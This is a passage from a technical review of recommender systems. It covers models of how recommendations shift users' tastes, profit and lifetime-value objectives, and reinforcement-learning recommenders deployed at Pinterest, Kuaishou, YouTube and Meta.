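If the recommender keeps showing the same item, the part of the user's taste that points along *q* grows by a factor of 1 + η each time, and the rest stays the same. The angle θ between taste and item therefore obeys

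$$\tan\theta_t = \frac{\tan\theta_0}{(1+\eta)^t}.$$

Suppose that η = 0.1 and Ben's liking for an item is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. His liking rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.995 after thirty. If it had started at −0.5, it would have fallen to −0.995 after thirty showings.

This makes it almost trivial to show people things they like. The recommender can pick any item a user likes even slightly and keep showing it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the gap between how much the user likes each recommendation and the maximum possible, summed over time, then stays below a fixed bound, however long this continues. Starting with an item the user likes more only lowers that bound.

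A myopic recommender shows each user the item closest to their taste. This moves the user's taste even closer to that item, so it remains the best match and the recommender never shows them anything else. Users' tastes converge on whichever items were nearest at the start, and the finer differences between users disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*. If a thousand users each like at least one of ten items, at most ten distinct tastes remain in the end.

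They therefore propose a different objective, *stationary tastes*, which rewards the recommender for keeping users as they were:

$$r_t = p_t^\top p_0.$$

Always showing the closest item does badly by this measure. If that item is 30 degrees from Ben's initial taste, his taste moves to match the item, and the reward in every later round is 0.87 instead of 1. A random mix can do better. If two items lie 30 degrees to either side of his taste and the recommender shows each half the time, their sideways pulls cancel on average.

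For the mix to work, the initial taste must be the *dominant eigenvector* of the average of $qq^\top$ over the items in the mix, that is, the direction in which the average pull is strongest. With two items at an angle φ on either side of Ben's taste, the pull is cos²φ along his taste and sin²φ across it, so the mix works only if φ is less than 45 degrees. If the items lie at 60 degrees, any slight lean towards one of them grows. With a suitable mix, the total shortfall grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds instead of in proportion to that number.

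The proof assumes that users become less impressionable over time and that the recommender knows their initial tastes. Dean and Morgenstern show that users' reactions contain enough information to tell nearby initial tastes apart, provided the recommender shows a varied enough set of items. They left a working estimation method to future research.

The choice of $p_0$ is also debatable. Ben's tastes on the day he joins may already reflect years of other companies' recommendations, and the objective penalizes a new interest even if he is glad to have it. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), which presents a control design for opinion networks, instead penalizes distance from where opinions would have settled without the recommender.

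### A bandit that assumes fixed tastes

Lankireddy and colleagues studied a recommender whose designers made a common mistake. It is a bandit that assumes that each user has a fixed taste ψ and estimates it from all past reactions. It shows item *k*, which has features $w_k$, with a probability proportional to $\exp(a\,w_k^\top\theta_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the current estimate. At a = 0 it picks at random, and the larger *a* is, the more it favours the items it rates highest. Meanwhile, the user's actual taste moves towards whatever the bandit shows, in this case $w_{A_t}$:

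$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \beta_t\,(w_{A_t} - \psi_t).$$

Users in this model move towards even the items they dislike, unlike in Dean and Morgenstern's model. The sensitivity $\beta_t$ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. If it equals 1/(t+1), a user's taste is the average of their starting taste and everything the bandit has shown them.

Tastes can settle only where they match the average of what the bandit shows to someone with those tastes. Take two items with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let *x* be the share of the time that the bandit shows the first. The condition becomes

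$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(2x-1)}}.$$

For *a* up to 2, the only solution is *x* = 0.5, so every user ends up halfway between the items. At *a* = 3, there are also solutions at 0.93 and 0.07. The even split is unstable, and users drift toward one item or the other depending on their initial tastes and early recommendations. In a simulation with three items, users with different initial tastes all converged at *a* = 7 but ended up in different places at *a* = 8.

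When many users share one bandit, they can also affect each other's tastes. In one simulation, the bandit had almost identical data about two users. When one of them accounted for only 2% of visits, the bandit couldn't distinguish them and gave both similar recommendations, which made their tastes alike. When both visited often, it learned to distinguish them and their tastes diverged.

The bandit wrongly assumes that tastes are fixed, yet its estimate is exactly right at every point where a single user's taste can settle. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a recommender discovered tastes people already had, because it may have helped create them.

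### Taste shift without planning

The models disagree about how people respond to a single recommendation.

| Model | Effect of showing a liked item | Effect of showing a disliked item | Where tastes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, δ > 0 | Interest rises | Interest falls | To ever greater extremes |
| Jiang and colleagues, δ < 0 | Interest falls | Interest rises | Near indifference |
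| Dean and Morgenstern, one item repeated | Taste moves closer | Taste moves away | To the item or its exact opposite |
| Lankireddy and colleagues | Taste moves closer | Taste moves closer | To an average of the items shown |

In all of these cases, a myopic recommender shifts users' tastes as a side effect. It isn't steering them, because it does not choose items for their effect on taste. Setting the discount factor to 0 removes any reward for changing users' tastes, but it doesn't prevent the changes. A long-horizon objective can add an incentive to exploit these shifts.

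Random recommendations also change users' tastes. Jiang and colleagues find that the change is slow, while Lankireddy and colleagues find that it erases initial differences altogether. A recommender's effect on taste is therefore best measured against a specific alternative, such as a bestseller list or no recommendations at all.

### Assumptions that data could test

The effect of recommendations on users depends largely on whether exposure makes people like something more or tire of it. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users get bored with highly similar recommendations, but their equation leaves out this effect. Ordinary logs are not enough to determine how exposure changes interest, because the recommender chose which users saw which items. A platform could instead pick users at random, show them an item more often than usual, and compare their later interest in it with that of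 everyone else.

The same experiment with disliked items would distinguish between two of the models. Repeated exposure should increase the dislike under Dean and Morgenstern's model and reduce it under Lankireddy and colleagues' model. Comparing new users with long-term users would test whether people become less impressionable over time.

Interest is harder to measure because nobody observes it directly, which Jiang and colleagues name as a main limitation of their work. Clicks on recommended items also reflect how prominently the platform displayed those items. Survey answers or unprompted searches would be better measures.

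The models also treat users as rather passive. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* reviews a 2021 model in which recommended articles made a reader's opinions more extreme, and the more extreme opinions increased engagement. But in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users who decide what to consume as their opinions change can limit the drift, although their friends can still influence them. Platforms that log what they show as well as what people choose can check how often users reject recommendations.

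Such logs would also help detect the effect on the records. A platform could give a small random group of users recommendations that don't depend on the model, train a second copy of the model on their data alone, and test both models on new users from that group. If the main model did worse despite training on far more data, its own past recommendations would be a likely cause.

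## Long-term profit as the objective

The models in the previous section score recommendations by clicks or by how much users like them. Companies usually run recommenders to make money, and how a company earns it determines what the reward should measure.

### Turning money into a reward

De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023), in *Economic Recommender Systems*, reviewed 135 studies of recommenders that use prices, profits or related ideas from economics. For a shop, one of the earliest methods they describe ranks items by expected margin:

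$$P(u \text{ buys } i)\,(\text{price}_i - \text{cost}_i)$$

A platform that lives on advertising earns money when users see or click on ads. If advertisers pay per click, each showing of ad *j*, called an impression, brings in on average

$$P(u \text{ clicks } j) \times \text{fee}_j.$$

If advertisers pay per impression, revenue depends on how many ads a user sees, and therefore on how long the user stays, but not on the probability of a click.

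A subscription service earns the same fee whatever the subscriber watches, so recommendations affect its income only through the probability ρ that the subscriber renews. The expected income from the next renewal is ρ × fee.

*Lifetime value* is the total profit a company expects from a user over the whole relationship, discounted to the present:

$$\text{LTV} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[m_t],$$

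where $m_t$ is the profit from the user in period *t*. A long-horizon recommender maximizes this sum if its reward is profit. If the profit is a constant *m* per month and the user renews with probability ρ each month, the sum is $m/(1-\gamma\rho)$. With γ = 0.99, a subscriber who brings in €10 a month is worth €168 at ρ = 0.95 and €202 at ρ = 0.96, so one percentage point of renewal adds a fifth to the subscriber's value.

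### Profitable items and lost customers

An insurer that pushes its most profitable plans may lose customers to a competitor. Hosein, Rahaman and colleagues (2019), in the workshop paper *Recommendations for Long-Term Profit Optimization*, put this risk into the objective. Product *k* brings a profit of $R_k$ if the customer buys it, which happens with probability $p_k$. With probability $q_k$, the customer rejects the product and never comes back. If similar products are always available, the expected total profit *V* from a customer satisfies

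$$V = \max_k \left[\,p_k R_k + (1-q_k)\,V\,\right], \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \max_k \frac{p_k R_k}{q_k}.$$

The best product is therefore the one with the highest expected profit relative to the risk of losing the customer. Here are two invented products that a camera shop might show Ben:

| | Designer camera bag | Memory card |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of purchase | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Profit per sale | €30 | €8 |
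| Probability that Ben leaves for good | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Expected margin | €6 | €4 |
| Lifetime value | €60 | €80 |

The bag has the higher expected margin, but the memory card has the higher lifetime value. If the shop discounts future profit by a factor γ per recommendation, the lifetime value becomes $pR/(1-\gamma(1-q))$, and the memory card is the better choice only if γ is above about 0.95.

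Hosein and colleagues also analyzed a simple market in which popular products have low margins ($R = 1 - p - \theta$, where θ is a small constant) and customers leave more often when they see products they are unlikely to buy ($q = \varepsilon(1-p)$). At θ = 0.01, the product that maximizes immediate profit is one that about half of customers would buy. Recommending a product that 90% would buy maximizes long-term profit, earning 67% more in the long run even though its margin is less than a fifth as large. (The published formula contains a small algebraic error and gives 64%.) Maximizing long-term profit gives customers more suitable products in this market only because Hosein and colleagues assumed that unsuitable ones drive customers away.

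In a test on MovieLens ratings, with invented profits that rose with a film's age, the long-term rule scored 63,667.13 on long-term profit and the short-term rule scored 63,667.11. Hosein and colleagues suspect the results were so close because the model was already recommending mostly older films.

### Putting a price on every click

Purchases are rare, which makes them a poor training signal on their own. The shopping-app data that Pei, Lin and colleagues (2019) used in *Value-aware Recommendation based on Reinforced Profit Maximization in E-commerce Systems* contain 670 million clicks and 60 million additions to shopping carts, but only 3 million purchases. Pei and colleagues therefore gave every action *x* on an item *i* a value in money:

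$$V(x,i) = P(\text{purchase} \mid x, i) \times \text{price}_i.$$

If the overall ratios applied to a €100 item, clicking on it would be worth about €0.45, adding it to the cart €5, and buying it €100.

The app shows 50 items at a time. The state includes the user's age, gender and spending level, the page number, the time, and each candidate's price and predicted rates of clicks and purchases. The policy doesn't pick items directly. In the basic version, it chooses three exponents for a scoring formula, and the app sorts the items by their scores:

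$$\text{score}(i) = (\text{click rate}_i)^a \times (\text{purchases per click}_i)^b \times (\text{price}_i)^c$$

With all three exponents at 1, the score is the expected sales value of showing the item. Raising *c* moves expensive items up the list, which can bring in more money from users who spend a lot.

The reward is the total value of the clicks and purchases on a page. Pei and colleagues trained the policy with an *evolution strategy*, which makes many copies of the policy with small random changes, scores each copy, and shifts the policy towards the changes that scored highest. Learning on live customers was too risky, so they used old logs and gave higher scores to copies that ranked clicked or purchased items near the top.

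Pei and colleagues compared their method with item-based collaborative filtering and with two models that learned to rank items from clicks and purchases, weighted by price. The offline test used data from the week after the training data. The live test ran for a week with at least a million users per method, and they published its results on an arbitrary scale.

| Method | Offline: expected sales | Offline: precision in top 20 | Live: sales | Live: click rate |
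|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 0.40 | 2.96% | 7.57 | 3.04 |
| Logistic regression | 0.49 | 3.45% | 8.95 | 3.26 |
| Neural network | 0.50 | 3.65% | 9.06 | 3.28 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 3.74% | 9.68 | 3.29 |

In the live test, reinforcement learning raised sales by 6.8% over the neural network, but users clicked on only 0.4% more items, so nearly all of the gain came from higher sales per click. Users may have bought more often after clicking or bought more expensive items, and the published figures do not separate the two. In an offline test, adding the values of carts and wishlists to the reward raised expected sales by another 3.1%.

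The "profit" in the title is gross merchandise value, the total price of the goods sold. An item sold at a loss counts as much as one sold at the same price with a large margin. The training also scored each page separately, so the recommender is myopic even though it learned by reinforcement learning. The value of a click includes the purchase it may lead to, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the customer is still using the app next month.

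### Stand-ins for profit

In their review, De Biasio and colleagues found nine studies that used reinforcement learning to increase long-term business value. They count only two as optimizing profit directly, including the study by Pei and colleagues. Six optimized engagement, and the ninth optimized a set of related business indicators. In one of the six engagement studies, advertisers paid for each click or conversion, so engagement was a source of revenue. In the other five, the link to profit was indirect, in that engaged users are more likely to stay. The review left out most research on reinforcement learning for recommenders because that research does not target business measures.

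One reason is a lack of data. Of the 21 public datasets that De Biasio and colleagues list as the most used, only one includes profits, and many researchers make up profit figures for the others. Companies know their margins but seldom publish results on them. Only one of the nine live A/B tests in the review, a two-week test in an Alibaba app store, reported profit. Profit rose by 32%, while the share of clicks that led to a purchase or similar action fell by 6%. Two weeks is too short to tell whether disappointed users would eventually have left.

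Engagement also only roughly predicts which users will return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that shallow, high-volume browsing is often a misleading sign of retention.

### The case for a longer horizon

A misleading headline gets a click today, but it disappoints the reader, who trusts the next headline less. A myopic recommender maximizes only immediate clicks, while a long-horizon recommender also accounts for the future visits it loses, so it stops showing clickbait once those losses outweigh the clicks. This works even if the company cares only about profit, and the company doesn't have to define clickbait because users' behaviour shows which recommendations disappointed them.

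In a small model from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a recommender with a horizon of one step always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon does not. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users whose interest declines during long sessions and who leave if quality stays low, so a platform that wants lasting engagement can gain by suggesting breaks.

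*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured the effect of search ads on users' later willingness to click. Two groups of users saw different selections of ads for about three months, and then both saw the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked came from what they had seen before. Users became more willing to click after seeing better ads and less willing after seeing worse ones. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which was good for both users and the business.

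Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected similar cases from social media. Facebook switched off several quality filters, including its clickbait filter, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

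The argument predicts these reversals, and the comparison groups at Facebook and Google make other explanations less likely. But Facebook's reversal took between a month and two years to appear, and Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks. A recommender that plans over a single visit, or even a few weeks, could still favour clickbait. People at these companies also chose the filters and the number of ads. The results show that a long-term incentive exists, but not that a reinforcement learner would find it in noisy data, where the effects are around half a percent.

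The incentive isn't equally strong everywhere. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) studied a nine-year experiment in which Facebook showed some users no ads in their feeds. Among 53,083 users, those with and without ads placed about the same value on Facebook. This suggests that removing ads would do little to keep people on Facebook. It is consistent with Google's result, which concerned willingness to click on ads.

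A user may return without being satisfied. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes in ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

### When dissatisfied users stay

Being able to leave a platform protects users only to the extent that they have good alternatives. In a model with identical users, *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) shows that creators who compete for engagement add more and more tricks until users are no better off than if they left. Random recommendations would serve these users better. A profit-maximizing company that planned ahead would have little reason to offer users much more than it takes to keep them.

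A recommender may even earn more by deliberately using up a customer's trust. De Biasio and colleagues describe a method that recommends the most relevant products when trust is low and shifts towards profitable ones once trust has recovered. In a nine-week email study with 260 people, this method earned more than twice the profit of recommendations based on relevance alone, although the researchers counted some highly rated items as purchases.

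Subscribers often keep paying for things they no longer want, and the lifetime-value formula counts those payments the same as payments from satisfied subscribers. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) studies cancellations at ten services when a customer's bank card expires or goes missing and they have to enter new card details to keep a subscription. Cancellations jumped in those months at all ten services. In a model where people forget to cancel, subscribers have an average 18% chance of actively reconsidering in a given month, so they take between five and six months on average to do so. Einav and colleagues estimate that inertia raises revenue by 87% on average if inattention explains it, and by 120% if the cause is the effort of cancelling.

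Habit causes a similar problem. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) distinguish between an item's *enrichment*, which is what the user gets out of it, and its *temptation*, which is its immediate appeal. In their model, people choose the item with the highest weighted average of the two. Suppose Ben gives enrichment a weight of 0.3 and temptation 0.7. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 scores 3.8, and a video clip with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 7 scores 5.5, so he picks the clip. If he does this every night, his return visits look like loyalty, even though he would get more out of the documentary.

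Recommending only enriching items does not solve this, because people may ignore them. One of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later without watching it. Anwar and colleagues instead maximize the enrichment of whatever the user chooses, including activities away from the platform. If a student should be revising for an exam, it may be best to recommend nothing. A platform that earns money from ads has little reason to adopt this objective.

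A lawsuit by US states against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, offers an example of lifetime value in practice. According to The Daily Beast, Meta estimated in 2018 that a 13-year-old user had a lifetime value of roughly $270, and an internal email called the number "core to making decisions about your business". The Washington State Attorney General's Office says the company used teenagers' higher tolerance for notifications to increase retention, although an internal document linked notifications to inattention and lower well-being. Meta replied that the complaint misrepresents its work to protect teenagers (Fortune, 2023).

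Some of the people harmed aren't customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Twitter in which users shared posts about political opponents roughly twice as often as posts about their own side. A reader may enjoy such a post and come back for more, while the person it attacks may not have an account. This harm reduces profit only if advertisers, regulators, app stores or the press hold the company responsible for it.

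Finally, a company can keep its customers happy by changing what they want. Suppose that Ben buys a product with a margin of €2 on half of his visits, so showing it is worth €1 per visit. He would buy a second product, with a margin of €10, only 5% of the time, so showing that one is worth €0.50. But if seeing the second product ten times raised his chance of buying it to 20%, showing it would be worth €2 per visit. The ten showings would cost the shop about €5 in lost profit, which it would recover within five more visits. A myopic recommender would never start showing Ben the second product, but a long-horizon one would if he kept coming back, and he would have no reason to leave because by then he would want that product. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* finds that a longer horizon can remove the incentive for clickbait but still make slower kinds of influence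 worthwhile, and that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

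## How long-horizon recommenders are trained and what has been deployed

If a shop shows Ben an unprofitable product ten times in order to profit later, its software needs to connect the later sale to recommendations from weeks before. This is hard to learn because there are far more possible recommendations than anyone could try, the available logs come from an older recommender, and the most important rewards are rare and arrive late. Some companies avoid much of the difficulty by predicting early signs that a user will stay, while others use reinforcement learning to estimate long-term value.

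### Predicting early signs of a return

Users of Pinterest save images, called Pins, to their own profiles. The site's ranking model already estimated how likely a user was to click on or save each Pin. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, added an estimate of the chance that the user would save the Pin and come back to it. A training example counts as positive if the user saves the Pin and then clicks on it in their profile within six days, or scrolls past it there on the same day. The model sorts the candidates by

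$$\text{score} = \sum_a u_a\, p_a + u_{\text{rev}}\, p_{\text{rev}},$$

where $p_a$ is the estimated probability of an action such as a click or a save, $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability of a save followed by a return, and each *u* is a weight. The best results came from weighting the new term 1.27 times as heavily as a save.

Pinterest tested this model on its Related Pins pages from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. The number of active users rose by 0.10%, total time spent by 0.39%, and clicks on Pins saved within the past week by 1.18%. The new term increased saves most for topics with a high predicted chance of a return, such as beauty and architecture, and tended to reduce them for finance and health.

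The label misses anything that happens after the first week. Few clicks come that late. Users click on 4.7% of saved Pins on the day they save them and 0.3% nine days later. Users who came back sooner were also active on more days in the following month, but Jiang and colleagues point out that this may be because active users come back sooner.

A later Pinterest project, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, began by looking for better early signs. It followed people who had been active on at most one day a week and asked what they did just before becoming regular users, which about 4% of them did. The engineers turned the findings into three kinds of label:

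- A discounted count of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation in the same session.
- A penalty when the user opens a Pin, closes it almost at once and does nothing further with it.
- A bonus when the user engages with a Pin unlike anything in their established interests.

They tested the labels on 1.5% of Pinterest's home feed traffic for three to four weeks. Counting later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%, and the deeper-session labels also raised weekly active users by 0.1%. Adding such labels to the model that ranks notifications raised weekly active users by about 0.11%.

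Short tests can mislead, as happened with this penalty. It first applied to any Pin a user closed within one second. Overall home feed results improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement fell among less regular users. The engineers then shortened the limit to half a second for those users, and a month-long test found 0.16% more successful sessions and 0.35% more time spent.

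The bonus for unfamiliar content comes closer to rewarding a change in users' tastes. It raised the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content by 0.18%, although these users may already have had the other interests.

Both Pinterest models learn by ordinary supervised prediction. Pinterest's engineers chose this method for the later model because they consider policy-gradient training hard to run across many parts of a site.

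### Learning the value of a relationship

A label with a fixed window omits whatever happens after the window closes. Q-learning accounts for this by including an estimate of all later rewards in the target for each action. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) used Q-learning at the Chinese video company Kuaishou to estimate the value of a continuing relationship between a viewer and a creator.

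Each viewer-creator pair has its own decision process. The state describes both people, their history together and the time since they last met on the platform. The action is a multiplier on the creator's ranking score. Four networks estimate the long-run numbers of clicks, substantial views, follows and paid gifts. Clicks occur in about 3% of training examples and gifts in only 0.01%, so the networks share part of their structure so that common events help train the estimates for rare ones.

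The next state in this process is the pair's next meeting, which may be weeks away. The company can't store full histories for every pair, and its logs contained the previous meeting only 47% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict the next state and used its prediction in the Q-learning target:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q(\hat s', a^*),$$

where $\hat s'$ is the predicted state and $a^*$ is the action that looks best there. The prediction network learned from pairs that had met at least twice, so it may be too optimistic about pairs that never meet again. Errors also matter more as the horizon grows. In the theoretical bound that Li and colleagues derive, an error in the predicted state can distort the values in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

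They tested the system on live streams in Kwai, a Kuaishou app, from July to October 2024, with more than 20 million users in the test group. Revenue rose by 38.64%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.43% to 60.31%, and the number of people sending gifts each week rose by 5.37%. The intervals are somewhat suspect because the method that Li and colleagues describe should give intervals centred on the estimates, but the estimate for a simpler version of the model is 11.90%, with an interval from 5.48% to 32.32%.

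It is also unclear how much of the gain came from looking ahead. Revenue rose by 11.90% with the simpler version, by 23.81% after the researchers added a network that predicts immediate gifts, and by 38.64% after they added one that predicts immediate rewards. They did not report a live test of the same system with the discount factor γ set to 0. In their offline simulation, the model beat the alternatives at every value of γ they tried.

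The effects were much smaller on Kuaishou's short-video feed. In a test on 20% of users in November and December 2024, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Even for a billion people, 0.021% is only 210,000, though Li and colleagues describe such a retention gain as millions of additional active users.

### Choosing a whole page

Kuaishou's system scores one creator at a time. A page usually shows several items, and ordinary Q-learning would need a separate value for every possible page.

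Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, made the problem manageable with a method called SlateQ, "slate" being their word for the set of items on a page. They assume that a user picks at most one item from the page, and that both the reward and the user's next state depend only on the item picked. The value of a page *A* is then an average of the values of its items:

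$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\, \bar Q(s,i).$$

Here $P(i \mid s,A)$ is the chance that the user picks item *i*, and $\bar Q(s,i)$ is the long-term value if they do. The software needs to learn only one value per item, and existing recommenders already predict which items users will click.

Suppose the camera shop shows Ben two products, and he leaves if he buys neither. Each of his three options, including leaving, has an appeal, and his chance of choosing it is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all three.

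| Option | Appeal | Long-term value if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Tripod | 3 | €10.90 |
| Console | 2 | €19.20 |
| Cheap memory card | 15 | €5.00 |
| Leave | 5 | €0 |

When the page shows the tripod and the console, Ben buys the tripod with probability 0.3 and the console with probability 0.2, so the page is worth €7.11. A page with the console and the memory card is worth only €5.15, because the card makes him less likely to buy the console.

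A quick way to build a page is to multiply each item's appeal by its value and take the items with the highest scores. Here the card scores 75, the console 38.4 and the tripod 32.7, so this method picks the worse page. Ie and colleagues show that a linear program finds the best page exactly, but they found the quick method works well in practice and used it in their live test on YouTube.

That system learned by *SARSA*, a relative of Q-learning. When a user in state *s* watches video *i*, earns reward *r* and then sees page *A′* in state *s′*, the estimate of $\bar Q(s,i)$ moves towards

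$$r + \gamma \sum_{j \in A'} P(j \mid s',A')\, \bar Q(s',j).$$

The second term uses the page that YouTube showed next, whereas Q-learning would use the best possible page. SARSA therefore estimates a video's value assuming the current recommender makes all the later choices.

In the live test, the model used the user's history and other features to estimate a long-term engagement value for each candidate video. This value replaced the estimate of immediate engagement in YouTube's otherwise unchanged ranking formula. For three weeks, a small share of homepage visitors got the new ranking, and their engagement rose significantly. The comparison model had the same network structure and inputs but predicted immediate engagement, so the result is unusually direct evidence that accounting for long-term engagement helped.

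The method's main weakness is its assumption that items a user ignores don't affect that user. In the 2019 model of interest described earlier, a user's interest changes every time an item is shown, even without a click. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a thumbnail might make a user curious about the item later, but they treat such effects as small.

### Learning from an older recommender's logs

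A *policy-gradient* method changes the odds of each recommendation directly, according to what followed it. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, used the policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE to train one of the models that pick candidate videos for YouTube. The input is the user's history, which a neural network compresses into a vector, and the output is a probability for each of millions of videos. Each logged recommendation *a* changes the network's parameters in the direction

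$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\; R\; \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

*R* is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, and $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes the recommendation more likely. The policy therefore becomes more likely to recommend videos that led to a lot of watching.

The fraction corrects for an older policy, β, having chosen what went into the log. If β showed a video once in 100 times and the new policy would show it once in 10, each logged showing counts ten times. This is called an *off-policy* correction.

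In a simulation with ten items, item 1 earns a reward of 1, item 2 earns 2, and so on up to 10, but the old policy shows the lowest-reward items most often. Without the correction, the new policy learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it, so it chooses the best item 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst. With the correction, the policy learns to choose the best item.

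An exact correction would also multiply by the fraction for every later recommendation. Ten fractions of 2 multiply to 1,024, so a few unusual histories could dominate the training. Chen and colleagues kept only the fraction for the current recommendation and capped it at about 20, which makes the estimates steadier but slightly biased. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues kept several fractions and got higher offline estimates of reward on a public dataset of music listening. Their horizon ends when the listener chooses a track without a recommendation.

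YouTube also had to adapt the method to pages with several videos. Ordinary REINFORCE keeps raising the probability of the single best video, even when that video is already certain to appear. For a page of *K* videos, Chen and colleagues multiplied each update by

$$\lambda_K = K\,(1-\pi(a \mid s))^{K-1}.$$

With *K* = 16, this factor is close to 16 for a very unlikely video, 3.3 for one with a probability of 10%, and 0.08 for one with a probability of 30%. Training therefore shifts to other videos once a video is likely to appear on the page.

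Chen and colleagues tested the changes one after another on live traffic, in experiments lasting several days.

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomized recommendations | +0.07% | Not stated |
| Off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjustment for pages of several videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The off-policy correction also nearly tripled the share of recommended items that the old model had not favoured. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions against adding these gains together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test.

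In these experiments, the test and comparison models used the same reward, which covered only the next 4 to 10 hours, so the gains came from better training methods. The results therefore provide little evidence about the value of looking ahead.

### Adding long-term value to an auction

Online advertising leaves less room to change the policy because advertisers bid for the space. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Meta that normally shows the ad with the highest score *f*, the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a *conversion*. A conversion is whatever the advertiser wants the user to do, such as buying or subscribing.

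The new system's inputs are a description of the user and one of the ad. A neural network estimates *Q*, the total number of conversions to expect if the user sees this ad now and the existing auction chooses all later ads. It learns by SARSA from the auction's own logs. This is *on-policy* learning, because the data come from the same policy whose value the network estimates, so it needs no correction like YouTube's. If the user comes back τ days later, the target is

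$$r + \gamma^{\tau} Q(s',a'),$$

where *a′* is the ad that the auction showed on that visit. The system then ranks ads by

$$(1-\alpha)\,f + \alpha\,Q.$$

If the values are exact, this can't reduce expected conversions. The ordinary auction already picks the ad with the highest *f*, so a different ad can win only if its *Q* is higher.

Meta set α to 0.96, but *f* and *Q* are on different scales, and the company kept the long-term part below 8% of the total score. An ad could therefore win on long-term value only if its ordinary score was within about 8% of the highest.

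The test lasted six weeks, with 40 million users in each group. Conversions rose by 4% to 10%, while the number of ads shown stayed about the same. Some of that gain may not come from looking ahead, since *Q* includes immediate conversions and does not depend on the bid. Adding it favours ads that people respond to over ads with high bids, even at γ = 0. Xu and colleagues compared the system only with the ordinary auction, so the effect of looking ahead remains unknown.

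Late rewards were the main practical problem. Meta could not store long histories for so many people, so it kept 15 days of interactions. If a user did not return in that time, the system treated their last visit as the end of the process. Xu and colleagues were working on a version that would keep up to 60 days.

### Graph networks as part of the state

Meta describes the user with demographic information, a summary of past interactions with the recommender, and a vector from graph networks pretrained on wider activity across its platform. The value network combines these with a description of the ad and outputs *Q*. SARSA trains only the value network. Pinterest's ranking model also uses graph-based vectors for its Pins.

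A *knowledge graph*, which links items through facts such as brand or compatibility, can supply vectors in the same way. This is useful when purchases are rare. For example, the graph can link a new tripod to the cameras it fits even if nobody has bought the tripod.

Precomputed vectors describe the graph but stay fixed during training on rewards. Meirom and colleagues instead trained their graph network and policy together, so the network could learn which parts of the graph mattered for control.

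Adding graph vectors does not remove the limits of modelling each user separately. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that each user's interests develop independently of everyone else's.

### How far the deployed systems plan

| System | Training method | Later rewards that count |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest return visits (Jiang and colleagues) | Supervised prediction | Up to 6 days after a save |
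| Pinterest deeper sessions | Supervised prediction | Rest of the session |
| Kuaishou creators (Li and colleagues) | Q-learning | Later meetings of the same pair |
| YouTube homepage (Ie and colleagues) | SARSA | An undisclosed number of days |
| YouTube candidates (Chen and colleagues) | REINFORCE | 4 to 10 hours |
| Meta ads (Xu and colleagues) | SARSA | About two weeks |

Supervised prediction and reinforcement learning are similar here because both estimate what would happen if one recommendation changed and the old recommender chose the rest. Pinterest's labels record what happened after a recommendation while the old recommender made the later choices. SARSA estimates the same kind of quantity but can extend the estimate beyond a fixed window. REINFORCE with YouTube's simplified correction also evaluates a recommendation by what followed under the old recommender.

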